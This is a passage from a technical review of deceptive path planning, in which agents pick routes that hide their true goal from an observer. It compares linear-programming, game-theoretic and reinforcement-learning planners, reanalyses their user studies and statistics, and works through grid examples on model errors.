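The program solves this by functional gradient descent. It starts with the path that an observer would expect, works out which small change to the path's shape would most reduce the objective, makes that change and repeats. It plans a path for an arm with seven joints in under a second. However, it stops when no small change helps, so it may miss a much better path, such as one on the other side of an obstacle.

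Dragan and colleagues also compared kinds of deception by asking 313 people to watch part of a movement and guess the goal. Exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity, and then by alternating between pointing to the true goal and to the decoy. Many viewers of the ambiguous movement were confident that the robot was heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle. Savas and colleagues cite the advantage of exaggeration as their reason for testing only exaggerated routes with people.

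### Two tests with people

In both studies, Savas and colleagues showed each participant one route, cut off after 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of its length. The participant guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each combination of method and cut-off had 20 participants.

The first study had 320 participants and used a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles, one true goal and one distant decoy. It compared four methods: the linear program, going to the decoy first, gradient descent, and a shortest route. Participants guessed wrong about ten times as often with the linear program as with the shortest route, and twice as often as with gradient descent. The linear program and the decoy-first route both misled people up to the halfway point, while gradient descent revealed the goal after the first quarter. Savas and colleagues had expected the decoy-first route to do well on this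 map, and they report no significant difference between it and the linear program.

The second study had 240 participants and four candidate goals, and left out the separate shortest route. Participants also named the goal they thought second most likely, which gave a stricter measure: how often the true goal was neither of their two guesses.

| The linear program compared with | First study | Second study |
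|---|---|---|
| Decoy first | No significant difference reported | More deceptive on all three measures |
| Gradient descent | More deceptive | More deceptive only when second guesses counted |
| Shortest route | More deceptive | Same route as decoy first |

Counting second guesses hardly changed the result for the linear program, but it made the other two methods look much less deceptive. People misled by gradient descent often still ranked the true goal second. This difference matters if an observer can guard two places, but the study found no significant advantage for the linear program over gradient descent if the observer can guard only one.

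In the second study, Savas and colleagues sent the decoy-first strategy to the decoy nearest the true goal. This was a poor choice because that decoy lay on a shortest route to the true goal, so the strategy produced no detour. Masters and Sardina's rule, which picks the decoy with the smallest radius of maximum probability, might have chosen another, because a decoy on a shortest route has the largest radius possible at its distance from the true goal. Neither study included Masters and Sardina's pruned search.

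The statistics for the first study also appear to contain a mistake. The degrees of freedom, 2 and 228, fit three methods and 240 participants, as in the second study. The first study's four methods and 320 participants would give 3 and 304. The reported tenfold and twofold differences don't depend on the degrees of freedom, but the significance test may.

Both studies had many participants, but each tested only one route per method on a single map, so the results are better evidence about those routes than about how the methods compare on maps in general. Cutting routes off at half their length also favours long detours, because an agent halfway along a detour may still be far from its goal.

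### Manhattan with a deadline

For their Manhattan test, Savas and colleagues took traffic speeds from Uber's public data and assumed that speeds on each road follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice in transport research. They then divided travel times into half-minute units.

The planner must account for how late the agent is, so each state combines a place with the time elapsed. A 40-minute limit gives 80 time values for every place. A strict limit of 14 steps on the running example would turn 63 cells into 945 pairs of a cell and a step count. Including the time also lets the policy respond to traffic, so an agent that is running late can turn towards its goal earlier than one that has met clear roads.

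A requirement to reach the goal within the time limit with a probability of at least 0.8 replaced the requirement to reach it with the highest achievable probability. With α = 1, a cost of 5 per move and no discount, the agent had time to feint towards the decoy under the 40-minute limit but not under the 30-minute one.

This shows that the method can handle a real road network with uncertain travel times, but not that the route would fool anyone, because no participants watched it. The observer model also gives every move the same cost, so it ignores the traffic that determines the agent's own travel time. An observer who knows that some roads are slow might draw different conclusions from the same route.

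Lowering the required probability can produce a policy that sometimes enters a decoy and never reaches the goal. If the planner on the grid must reach T with a probability of only 0.8, the policy with the lowest average cost is to go to the cell below D, enter D in one trip out of five, and continue to T in the other four. Entering D ends the trip at almost no further cost, so the average cost falls from 8.29 to 6.89. On the trips that end at D, the agent does what the observer expects and fails at its task. A user who accepts a late arrival but not a failure to arrive needs a further constraint, such as a ban on entering decoys.

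### How far the claim of optimality goes

Savas and colleagues describe their policies as globally optimal, which is correct for the problem they pose. In a linear program, a solution that no small change can improve is optimal, so the planner can't get stuck at a worse one, as gradient descent can. A policy that remembered its route couldn't do better either. Any policy that reaches the goal in finite expected time, with or without memory, has occupancies that satisfy the same constraints, so its cost can't be lower than the minimum.

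The guarantee holds only for the assumed dynamics, candidate goals, priors and efficiency parameter. On the grid, the 18-step detour is optimal if α = 1, but if the observer's α is actually 5, the straight climb is better. When moves are uncertain, the belief formula is an approximation, so the policy is optimal for the approximate beliefs. Savas and colleagues left for future work the question of how sensitive their policies are to errors in the observer model.

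The cost function also has to measure what the agent is trying to achieve. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* runs the same linear programs on maps where the observer can place an obstacle. On one map, the exaggeration cost produced a shortest route at every discount tested, and the ambiguity cost did so at every discount except 0.5. Both programs minimized their cost functions, but the resulting routes did nothing to draw the obstacle to the wrong place. Replacing only the belief costs with costs based on the observer's choice of obstacle produced useful feints.

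A planner can find a good route without planning the whole trip in advance. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, call the linear programming method foundational but point out that planners of this kind must solve the whole problem again when a goal, an obstacle or a limit changes. Their planner plans only a few moves ahead. It lists every possible sequence of, say, three moves and gives each one a score C, which is lower if the moves bring the agent closer to the true goal or the decoy. It then picks a sequence at random with a probability proportional to exp(−λC), so a large λ makes it choose the lowest-scoring sequence nearly every time. After the agent has moved, the planner starts again from the new position, and a schedule shifts the weight from the decoy to the true goal during the trip.

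On the small map that Savas and colleagues used, this planner closely followed the linear program's route with λ = 12 and strayed further from it with λ = 4. But Fang and colleagues had tuned its settings for the comparison, including a schedule for when to exaggerate. The test shows that looking three moves ahead can reproduce the optimal route, but it doesn't show that a user could find the right settings without knowing that route. The planner also models only distances to the goals, not the observer's beliefs, so it can't measure how misleading a detour is or determine when the detour has gone far enough. Although it guarantees less than the linear program, it adapts more easily. In simulations, it avoided obstacles locally and followed a decoy that moved during the trip. In the linear program, the decoy's movement would change the cost of every state.

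### Teams and the allocation of resources

The unknowns in the linear program can also describe a large team that follows one policy. In that case, x(s,a) is the share of the team that passes through state s and takes action a. Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, use this to hide how a team will divide itself among several places. For example, an observer might know that half of a group of drones will go to one site and the other half to one of two other sites, but not which of the two. Each candidate goal is a division of the team, and the planner requires the right share to arrive at every site.

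Chen and colleagues measure deception differently. For each candidate division i, they calculate the policy πᵢ that a maximum-entropy observer would expect. Every action then earns

log( πᵢ(s,a) / π₁(s,a) ),

where π₁ is the policy expected for the true division. The sum of these terms shows how much better the team's movements fit the decoy than the truth. It is the quantity used in a likelihood-ratio test, a standard statistical test for choosing between two explanations. The terms are fixed numbers, so exaggeration is still a linear program. The planner solves one for each decoy division and keeps the best result. For ambiguity, it minimises the largest statistical distance between the team's behaviour and any of the expected policies. This objective isn't linear, but it is convex, so standard solvers can still find a global optimum.

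They divide each trip into a deceptive phase with a fixed number of steps and a phase in which the team takes the quickest way to its sites. They limit the deceptive phase because the statistical distance over a whole trip can be infinite when two candidate divisions involve different sites. The running example suggests another reason. With α = 1 and shortest distances as values, each step to the left adds 2 to a single agent's total and each step to the right subtracts 2, as long as the agent stays between columns −3 and 3 until it reaches T. The total over a complete trip to T is therefore always −8, whatever detour the agent takes. A detour increases the total only if the counting stops before the agent comes back. The length of the deceptive phase, which the user has to choose, therefore serves the same purpose as the deadline and the discount for a single agent.

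In an online study, 320 participants watched five sample paths and guessed where the team would end up, and 317 of them gave usable answers. Their scores combined correctness with confidence. Both kinds of deception lowered the scores compared with honest movement, especially before step 16 of 20, and exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity. Half of the participants knew the study was about deception, but this made no consistent difference.

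People also did better when the honest paths led to sites near the start than when they led to distant ones. The result was similar when the researchers mirrored the map, so it didn't come from a preference for one side of the screen. Chen and colleagues conclude that people tend to expect nearby destinations. A planner could represent this tendency by giving nearby sites a higher prior.

Planning for a team as one flow works because its members are interchangeable and follow the same policy. Fang and colleagues plan for agents with individual goals and shared limits, such as a common energy budget, and their planner may have to compare every combination of moves. With four possible moves and a three-step horizon, that means up to 64 sequences for one agent, 4,096 for two and nearly 17 million for four. They suggest discarding unpromising sequences early or planning separately for agents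 whose costs don't depend on each other.

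## Why the planner must know how the environment behaves

The linear program of Savas and colleagues can't start without the transition probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that much of the research on deceptive path planning assumes a known environment, and Lewis and Miller make a similar point about most successful methods. The argument that a planner of this kind needs to know the dynamics runs as follows:

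1. To predict what the observer will believe, the planner needs the cost-to-go for every candidate goal, which is the lowest expected cost of reaching that goal from the agent's current state.
2. The cost-to-go depends on the dynamics, because the cost of a trip depends on where each action leads.
3. To compute a policy that reaches the true goal, the planner needs the dynamics again.
4. A planner without the dynamics can therefore neither predict the observer's belief nor guarantee that the agent will finish its task.

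The first premise holds only for observers who judge goals by efficiency. A planner needs only the goals' positions to fool an observer who looks at which goal the agent is facing. Fang and colleagues, for example, use a score that compares the agent's direction of movement with the directions to the true goal and the decoy. But an observer who knows that a river or wall lies between the agent and a goal has good reason not to judge by direction alone.

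### Where the dynamics enter each method

- Masters and Sardina's planners work on maps where every move has a certain outcome, so their formulas contain no probabilities. The dynamics are in the shortest-path costs, because the map determines which place follows each move. The cost difference and the radius of maximum probability both come from these costs.
- In the robber example of Ornik and Topcu, the police reconsider by checking which banks the last move brought closer. The planner has to know where a move leads to predict this, and it uses the transition probabilities again to solve the MDP whose states are pairs of a position and a belief.
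- Liu and colleagues computed a Q-function for each candidate goal by value iteration, which averages over the possible next states. Their planner also uses the true goal's Q-function to discard actions that make too little progress.
- Savas and colleagues use the transition probabilities in the soft Q-values for every goal, then in the highest achievable probability of arrival, the flow constraint and the constraint on reaching the true goal. The discount on distant states depends on the smallest number of steps to each state, so it requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.
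- Kim and colleagues use them in the flow constraint and in another constraint that sets a minimum expected number of visits to the most rewarding states. Their attacker needs them too. One of its algorithms computes the best policy for each reward function it tries, and another calculates how often the agent would visit each state.

### A wall the agent does not know about

An error in the agent's model of the dynamics can ruin the deception without affecting the task. Suppose a wall runs between columns −1 and 0 of the grid from row 1 to row 7, and the observer knows about it but the agent does not. An agent on the right of the wall can reach D only by going back down to row 0 or up to row 8 to cross.

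The planner sends the agent straight up column 0, expecting the observer to stay undecided. With α = 1 and the cost-difference rule, the observer's actual belief is very different:

| Steps taken | Distance to T | Distance to D on the planner's map | Actual distance to D | Probability of T the planner expects | Observer's probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
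| 1 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The first step up makes the trip to D longer, so an agent bound for D would probably have gone left. After the second step, the observer is almost certain. The route's exaggeration cost is 18.58, about the same as turning right at once on the open grid, instead of the expected 12.72.

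The agent still reaches T in 10 steps, and every move works as the planner expected. Nothing the agent experiences shows that the deception failed, because the planner's error is about the route to D, which the agent never takes. A deceptive planner must therefore know the routes to goals the agent will never visit, whereas a planner that only has to reach T can ignore the ground between the agent and D.

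A planner that knew about the wall would choose a different route. With the wall, the two goals are 12 steps apart instead of 8, so the radius of maximum probability rises from 4 to 6, and every 10-step route reveals T with its first step. But the agent can go one column left, climb to row 8, cross above the wall and come down to T. This route takes 16 steps and has an exaggeration cost of 12.29. The observer does not favour T until the agent is fewer than 6 steps from it.

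The same wall can also affect the task. Suppose the planner had chosen the 14-step detour through column −2. The agent would climb to row 6, turn right and find its way blocked at (−1,6). It would then be 9 steps from T, so the trip would take at least 18 steps.

A planner still needs a map when a game replaces the observer model. In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) do not assume that the agent knows how the observer makes inferences. Their observer is a defender that places resources at either of two goals as the agent moves and cannot take them back. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. When every move costs 1, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to add a unit at the goal it initially thought more likely if the agent has just come closer to that goal than ever before,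 and at the other goal otherwise.

The wall also affects this strategy, because the strategy depends on distances. Suppose the defender initially thinks D is more likely. On the open grid, an agent that climbs column 0 gets closer to D with each of its first six steps, and the defender places only 4 units at T. With the wall, the first four steps bring the agent no closer to D than it was at the start, and the defender places 8 units at T. Rostobaya and colleagues work without a known observer model but still assume that both sides know the graph, the goals and the prior probabilities.

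### The true dynamics and the observer's assumptions

The wall example involves two models of the environment. The true dynamics determine where the agent goes and what reward it receives, while the dynamics the observer assumes determine what the observer believes. Most deceptive planners use one model for both purposes. Ornik and Topcu state that the agent and the observer both know the transition probabilities, and Savas and colleagues use the same probabilities to predict the observer's belief and to plan the agent's moves.

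*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes an observer-aware MDP with one transition function for what actually happens and a separate one for each type of agent that the observer considers. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet note that if none of the observer's models matches the agent's actual transitions, rewards and end states, the agent's behaviour will probably not fit any type perfectly.

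This distinction matters even when the planner's map is correct. Suppose the wall exists, the agent climbs column 0 to (0,6), and the planner assumes that the observer has the same map as it does:

| Wall on the planner's map | Wall on the observer's map | Probability of T the planner expects | Observer's probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.50 |
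| Yes | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the planner knows about the wall but the observer doesn't, the planner rejects the straight climb as too revealing and may send the agent on the 16-step route. The climb would take only 10 steps and keep this observer undecided for six of them. The planner needs the true map to move the agent and the observer's map to predict the observer's belief. The agent can discover walls by exploring, but exploring doesn't show which walls the observer knows about.

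The assumed dynamics matter more when the observer cannot always see the agent. In the model of Lepers and colleagues, the observer fills the gaps by calculating how likely the agent is to have reached each possible state. The transition probabilities then enter the belief update directly, as well as through the cost-to-go. The planner has to follow this calculation, and Lepers and colleagues assume that the agent knows what the observer has seen.

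### Estimating the dynamics first

One objection is that the agent can learn the dynamics before it plans. It could try each action several times, count which states follow, and use the frequencies as transition probabilities. The planner would then need only a good estimate of the dynamics, and the question is how good that estimate must be.

How accurate the map must be to predict the observer's belief depends on α. The log-odds of T over D combine four costs, from the start and from the current position to each of the two goals. If each cost is off by half a step, the log-odds may be off by 2/α. A predicted probability of 0.50 could then actually be 0.88 with α = 1, but at most 0.60 with α = 5. The planner therefore needs the most accurate map when the observer expects efficient behaviour.

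Errors that affect all goals alike do much less harm. If every estimated distance is 10 per cent too long, the planner expects a probability of 0.90 in column 1 instead of 0.88. The wall is harmful because it changes the distance to only one goal. Practice is also unlikely to correct an error that affects only one goal, since an agent that practises reaching T has little reason to explore the way to D.

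A small error in the planner's model of the environment can make its guarantee of completing the task worthless. Suppose each move on the open grid fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The user wants the agent to reach T within 14 steps with probability at least 0.8. A planner whose model omits these failures can choose the 14-step detour, which reaches T on time only if every move succeeds. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The 12-step detour allows for two failures and would succeed with probability 0.84.

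Testing may not reveal the problem. If the agent tries a move 20 times, there is a 12 per cent chance that the move never fails, which would make the estimated failure rate zero. But the estimate doesn't have to be exact. A planner that put the failure rate at 0.05 would also reject the 14-step detour, because at that rate the route would succeed less than half the time.

Proven limits on lost reward also depend on accurate transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues compare the deceptive policy with the best honest one under the same transition probabilities. If these are estimates, the limit applies to the estimated network, and the loss on the real network may exceed it.

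### Whether values are enough

Another objection is that the planner does not need transition probabilities if it already has the values, which is correct for predicting beliefs. The maximum-entropy formula uses only each goal's values at the start state and the current state, and Liu and colleagues' rule uses only Q-values. A planner with accurate Q-values for every goal can choose ambiguous actions without representing the dynamics.

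Value iteration computes the values from the environment's dynamics. An agent can also learn them by trial and error, but Lewis and Miller found that agents trained separately for each goal mostly explored the direct routes to their own goals, so their values were inaccurate along deceptive routes. Even with perfect values for every goal, the linear program would still need the transition probabilities, because its flow constraint uses them to calculate how often the agent will visit each state.

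Some methods use distances instead of a full model. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) criticise earlier work for requiring perfect knowledge of the environment. They train a policy on six small grids and then use it on new maps, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. But the policy also receives the shortest-path distance from each visible place to every candidate goal. Calculating these distances requires a map of the whole area, so the policy still depends on the dynamics beyond the agent's view.

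In a simulated forest, Fatemi and colleagues replace shortest-path distances with straight-line distances, which require no map of the trees. This approximation is reasonable when obstacles are small and the agent can walk around them. It fails for the wall because every cell in column 0 is the same straight-line distance from T and D, so the straight climb again looks perfectly ambiguous.

Fang and colleagues' planner has the same limitation, although the agent senses obstacles as it moves. The planner rules out moves into obstacles, but its ambiguity cost is the difference between the straight-line distances to the two goals. In column 0 this cost is zero with or without the wall. An agent could therefore detect the wall next to it and still climb, because the planner does not recalculate the distance to D around the wall.

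### Planning for an uncertain model

A planner that is unsure of the dynamics could prepare for the worst case. Ornik and Topcu's robust planners do this for uncertainty about the observer, but they keep the environment's transition probabilities fixed. Applying the same methods to the environment is harder because changing the dynamics also changes what the observer can infer from each state.

Suppose the planner does not know whether the wall exists but knows that the observer does. The exaggeration costs of the two routes are:

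| Route to T | Steps | Cost without the wall | Cost with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | 10 | 12.72 | 18.58 |
| One column left, up to row 8, right to column 0, down to row 6, then right | 16 | 11.87 | 12.29 |

The 16-step route has the better worst case. If there is no wall, though, the agent has climbed two rows too far, and the ordinary 16-step detour through column −3 would have cost only 8.30.

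A simpler method is to give each cell its worst possible cost and then plan as usual. This overstates the cost of the robust route at 13.87, a total that neither map produces, because the cells to the left of the wall reveal more when the wall is absent and those to the right reveal more when it is present. The method also doesn't ensure that the route exists on both maps, which the planner must do.

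*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* studies an environment that the observer can change during the trip by placing an obstacle. The planner has a list of the possible obstacles and computes values for every combination of obstacle and goal. The paper compares its deceptive planners with a conservative one that prepares for the worst obstacle. The conservative planner always reached the goal but took long routes, and the user could not adjust how much extra distance to accept. When the observer acted at a moment that mattered, the deceptive planners produced shorter trips than the conservative one or did about as well. This is evidence that predicting the observer's choice can be better than preparing for the worst, but only when the planner knows all the possible changes in advance.

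Other recent methods relax different assumptions. Cao and colleagues study an observer that learns between encounters while the environment stays the same. Fang and colleagues allow the environment to change but do not model the observer's belief. Neither method predicts a belief from dynamics that the agent is still learning. This is difficult because each new observation of the environment may change the predicted belief far from the agent. The wall, for example, changes the belief in every cell from row 1 to row 7.

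### When moves have uncertain outcomes

Even with the right transition probabilities, Savas and colleagues' belief formula is only approximate when moves can fail. Suppose that on the windy grid, an attempted move up from (0,0) succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the wind carries the agent right. Either way, the agent is then 9 steps from T. It is 9 steps from D if the move succeeds and 11 if it fails, for an average of 9.2. With α = 1 and distances from the windless map, the formula makes the log-odds of T too low by 0.2 after a successful move and too high by 1.8 after a failed one.

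The error averages zero over many trips because gusts are nine times rarer than successful moves, but it may not cancel on a single trip. Its standard deviation is 0.6 after one move and about 1.5 after six. An error of 1.5 in the log-odds would change a probability of 0.50 to 0.82. If gusts occurred once in 100 moves, the standard deviation after six moves would be about 0.5. The planner must therefore know how random the environment is to judge whether the formula is safe to use.

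### How the problem grows

A full model also takes a lot of computation on large maps. Fang and colleagues test their planner on a grid of 375 by 375 cells. With four moves per cell, the linear program would have about 560,000 unknowns. Tracking 80 possible times as well, as in the 40-minute Manhattan test, would raise this to about 45 million.

The number of goals matters less, since each goal adds only one run of soft value iteration. If the observer can also choose among obstacles, the planner needs a run for every combination of goal and obstacle, so five goals and four obstacles require 20 runs instead of five.

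The planning problem grows faster when a method tracks more of the observer's reasoning. Lepers and colleagues plan over pairs of a state and a belief, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Standard methods for solving the game of Rostobaya and colleagues consider every possible history of moves. The number of histories is infinite because an agent can wander for any length of time before reaching its goal. Even if every trip must end, there are too many histories to consider on big graphs. Rostobaya and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of their game to construct an equilibrium directly.

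Fang and colleagues' planner avoids this growth because it looks only a few moves ahead and needs only the agent's surroundings and the positions of the goals. Predicting the observer's belief exactly requires the cost of the whole remaining trip to every goal, which a three-move search cannot supply unless it has already been calculated.

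## Deceiving from learned values when no model is given

An agent that already has a Q-function for every candidate goal can choose deceptive actions without looking up where they lead. Liu and colleagues built two planners that work this way.

### The ambiguity model

The ambiguity model keeps the observer undecided while the agent makes progress. At every step, the planner:

1. discards the actions that bring the agent no closer to its true goal
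2. uses the Q-difference formula to predict how probable each candidate would seem to the observer after each remaining action
3. takes the action that leaves these probabilities with the highest entropy.

At the start of the grid, moving left or down would lead away from T, so the planner discards those moves. Moving right would raise the probability of T to 0.88, which has an entropy of 0.53 bits. Moving up would leave it at 0.50, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the agent climbs. At (0,6), another move up would keep the observer undecided but would lead away from T. Only the move right remains, and the agent reaches T in 10 steps.

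The first step stops the agent from going up and down column 0 forever, but it also rules out any detour towards a decoy. On a grid with four moves, each move changes the distance to T by exactly one, so an agent that always gets closer takes a shortest route. Liu and colleagues' maps also allow diagonal moves, which have length 1.41. With these moves, T is 7.66 from the start. A step to the right has length 1 but brings the agent only 0.41 closer. The planner may still choose that step, so its routes can be longer than the shortest.

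With several decoys, an agent that tries to stay ambiguous between all of them tends to zigzag. The planner therefore leaves a decoy out of the entropy calculation when an action leads away from it, and reconsiders the decoy at the next step. In an example with three decoys, the agent dropped one at each of three turns and took a shorter route. Because the planner could drop every decoy at once and leave no ambiguity, the user can set a minimum number to keep.

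Two formulas in Liu and colleagues' paper don't match their explanation. The rule for choosing an action selects the one with the lowest entropy, although they clearly mean the highest. The measure of progress is the new action's Q-value minus the change in Q-value since the start. With their reward of 10,000 for arriving, the result is positive for almost any action, so the planner would discard almost none. Comparing the new action's Q-value with the previous action's would give the behaviour they describe.

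### The irrationality model

The irrationality model gives the agent a bonus for behaviour that fits none of the candidate goals. It adapts the idea behind Masters and Sardina's recogniser for irrational agents. The score for a sequence of actions O is

irrationality = 1 − max Δ_G(O),

where Δ_G(O) is the total Q-difference for goal G. The score is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it rises as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. The planner picks the action with the highest value of

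(1 − k) × Q-value for the true goal + k × irrationality,

after rescaling the Q-values in each state to run from 0 to 1. The weight k lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues write it as α, but it has nothing to do with the observer's efficiency parameter.

At the start of the grid, moving up scores (1 − k) + k = 1. Moving down wastes two steps whichever goal the agent has, so that move has an irrationality of 3 and scores 3k. The agent heads for T if k is below one third and walks down if k is above it. The same comparison holds at every later step, so on an endless open grid an agent with k above one third never turns back. The change was more gradual on Liu and colleagues' maps, where an agent with a weight of 0.15 wandered and one with a weight of 0.3 wandered more.

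Walking down column 0 leaves a naive observer's probability for T at 0.5. The bonus makes more sense against an observer who treats wasted steps as a reason for doubt.

### How well the two models deceived

Liu and colleagues compared the two models with an honest agent on 40 route-finding problems, with three or five candidate goals, and on 10 maps of the game Pacman. A naive recognition program estimated the probability of each goal after every tenth of a route. They then calculated simulation, which is how far the probability of the most probable decoy goal exceeded that of the true goal, and averaged it over the route.

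| Agent | Average simulation | p-value against the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | – |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Irrationality model, weight 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.009 |
| Irrationality model, weight 0.5 or 0.6 | −0.009 | below 0.001 |

The paper gives the larger weight as 0.5 in the experiment description and the discussion of path costs, but as 0.6 in the statistical results. Both values probably refer to the same setting, but the text doesn't show which is correct.

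All the averages are negative, so the true goal was typically still ahead of the best decoy, or about level with it for the most irrational agent. The evidence for the ambiguity model is fairly weak, because its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The paper describes the tests as both paired and independent, but the 98 degrees of freedom fit two independent samples of 50. A paired test would have compared the agents on each map and might have detected smaller differences.

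The irrationality model deceived the program more, but its routes were much longer. With the larger weight, some were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model's routes were the shortest of the deceptive ones, and were slightly longer with five goals than with three.

The way checkpoints are sampled may also favour wandering. If an agent wanders near the start for three quarters of a long route and then heads straight for its goal, most of the checkpoints fall in the wandering part, even though the last quarter may be longer than an honest agent's whole trip.

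### Where the Q-functions came from

In the route-finding problems, Liu and colleagues computed the Q-functions by value iteration, so the planner still depended on the dynamics, although it did not use them while choosing actions.

In Pacman, the agents did learn from experience, through Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, a Q-learning agent makes the update

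Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where η, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The update uses only what happened, so it needs no transition probabilities. But it corrects values only for actions the agent has tried, whereas value iteration covers the whole map.

Later summaries leave out the Pacman agents. Lewis and Miller write that Liu and colleagues used value iteration in their evaluation, and Fatemi and colleagues call value iteration a core element of the approach. The omission matters because the ambiguity model also hid the agent's goal in Pacman better than honest behaviour did, which suggests that learned Q-functions can sometimes be good enough for deception. The evidence is limited because the significance tests combined the Pacman maps with the route-finding ones. The Pacman agents also represented values as weighted sums of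 features, which may have helped by letting them apply what they learned in one state to similar states.

### Why honest practice explores the wrong places

Lewis and Miller tested the ambiguity model with learned Q-functions on the route-finding maps. It performed badly because the learner for each candidate goal had trained mostly on direct routes to that goal, while the deceptive route ran between them.

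Suppose a learner on the grid has fully learned how to reach T and takes each of the 210 shortest routes equally often. It passes through (0,3) on one trip in six, but through (0,6) on only one trip in 210. The straight climb, however, needs accurate values all the way up column 0.

Errors in the learned Q-values can distort both parts of the ambiguity model. If the Q-value for moving away from T is too high, the planner doesn't discard the move, and the agent may go in circles. If the learner for D underestimates by 2 the value of moving up from (0,5), the planner calculates that the move would raise the probability of T to 0.88. It calculates the same probability for moving right, so it doesn't favor continuing up. The error also stays in the total Q-difference for the rest of the path, because the earlier terms cancel only when the values are accurate.

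Lewis and Miller saw both kinds of failure. On some maps, the agent moved away from the true goal without approaching a decoy. On others, it entered an unfamiliar area and never reached its goal.

### Training on the deceptive route

Their remedy is the deceptive exploration ambiguity model, or DEAM. Each candidate goal still has its own learner, but the learners practise together on the routes that the deceptive policy chooses. Every learner has an actor, which proposes actions, and a critic, which estimates Q-values. A training step works as follows:

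1. Each actor proposes one action for the current state.
2. The program discards proposals that make too little progress towards the true goal.
3. For each remaining proposal, it uses the critics to predict the observer's belief and calculates the entropy.
4. It picks a proposal at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(entropy / τ).
5. The agent acts and receives a separate reward for each candidate goal.
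6. Every learner stores the experience with its own reward and later learns from it.

Because the deceptive policy chooses the actions, the learners train in the places the agent will visit when it deceives. Sharing experience makes training more efficient, since each move provides data for all candidates. This requires learners that can learn from actions they did not choose, and Lewis and Miller used soft actor-critic, a standard method of this kind. They note that the ambiguity model could also share experience, but its learners would still explore the wrong places.

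The random choice in step 4 prevents an early mistake from reinforcing itself. At the start of training, one learner's Q-values may be much larger than the others'. Actions that rank low in its Q-values then produce large Q-differences and low entropy, so a planner that always chose the highest-entropy action would keep choosing that learner's proposals. This would earn the learner more reward and raise its Q-values further. The temperature τ starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth after each training episode. The planner chooses a move with an entropy of 1 bit over one with 0.53 bits about 62 per cent of the time when τ = 1, and about 99 per cent when τ = 0.1.

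Actors also make the method usable when an agent can choose any speed and direction. DEAM cannot compare infinitely many actions, so it compares only one proposed action per candidate goal. When it calculates Q-differences, it treats the actor's output as the best action.

The short list can leave out the most deceptive move. On the grid, the actor for T might propose moving right while the actor for D proposes moving left. The program discards the move left, so the agent goes right and reveals its goal, even though moving up would have kept the observer undecided. If each actor chose evenly between its two best moves, the agent would reveal its goal this way a quarter of the time.

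### What DEAM achieved

Lewis and Miller used the same 40 route-finding problems as Liu and colleagues, and the results below are averages over all 40. The observer is again a naive recognition program that only watches. Lewis and Miller also tested the agents against a pursuer.

| Agent | Average probability of the true goal | Path cost | Steps after the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
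| Ambiguity model, value iteration | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity model, learned values | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

DEAM performed similarly to the version that knew the dynamics. The two did not differ significantly in path cost or in the probability of the true goal, although that does not prove they are equally good. The ambiguity model with learned values took much longer routes, and its goal was exposed for longer.

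Lewis and Miller summarise the path costs as 1.1 times the optimum for DEAM and 1.6 times for the ambiguity model with learned values, but the averages in the table imply about 1.26 and 2.05. The summary may use medians, which a few very long routes hardly affect. In their training curves, the ambiguity model's cost is even higher, about four times the optimum after training.

Training lasted 2.4 million steps for problems with three goals and 3 million for those with five. DEAM's path costs settled after about 70 per cent of these steps, while the ambiguity model's had not settled by the end. DEAM also did better in 32 problems with continuous movement, where its average path cost was 69.5, compared with 131 for the ambiguity model. These problems did not include the maze map because even an honest agent took too long to train on it.

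### Agents that look deceptive because they never arrive

The learned ambiguity model has the lowest average probability of the true goal in the table. Lewis and Miller explain that this average is misleading because it includes trips on which the agent never reached its goal. An agent must reveal its goal near the end of a successful trip, but it may never do so if it gets lost.

On the grid, an agent that climbs column 0 and turns right to T produces an average probability of 0.64 over the ten cells before T. An agent that moves up and down column 0 until time runs out produces an average of 0.50. If the trip ends when time runs out, the second agent also has no steps after its last deceptive point, so it scores better on both measures even though it never reaches T.

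The same problem limits how users can adjust DEAM. The pruning threshold sets how much progress an action must make, so loosening it should in principle allow longer, more deceptive routes. When Lewis and Miller loosened it, the true goal did look less probable, but the agent moved about between the candidate goals without arriving. They also tried starting with a loose threshold and tightening it during training. The agent still often failed to arrive unless the threshold tightened quickly, so they kept it strict throughout.

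### Learning a policy that works on new maps

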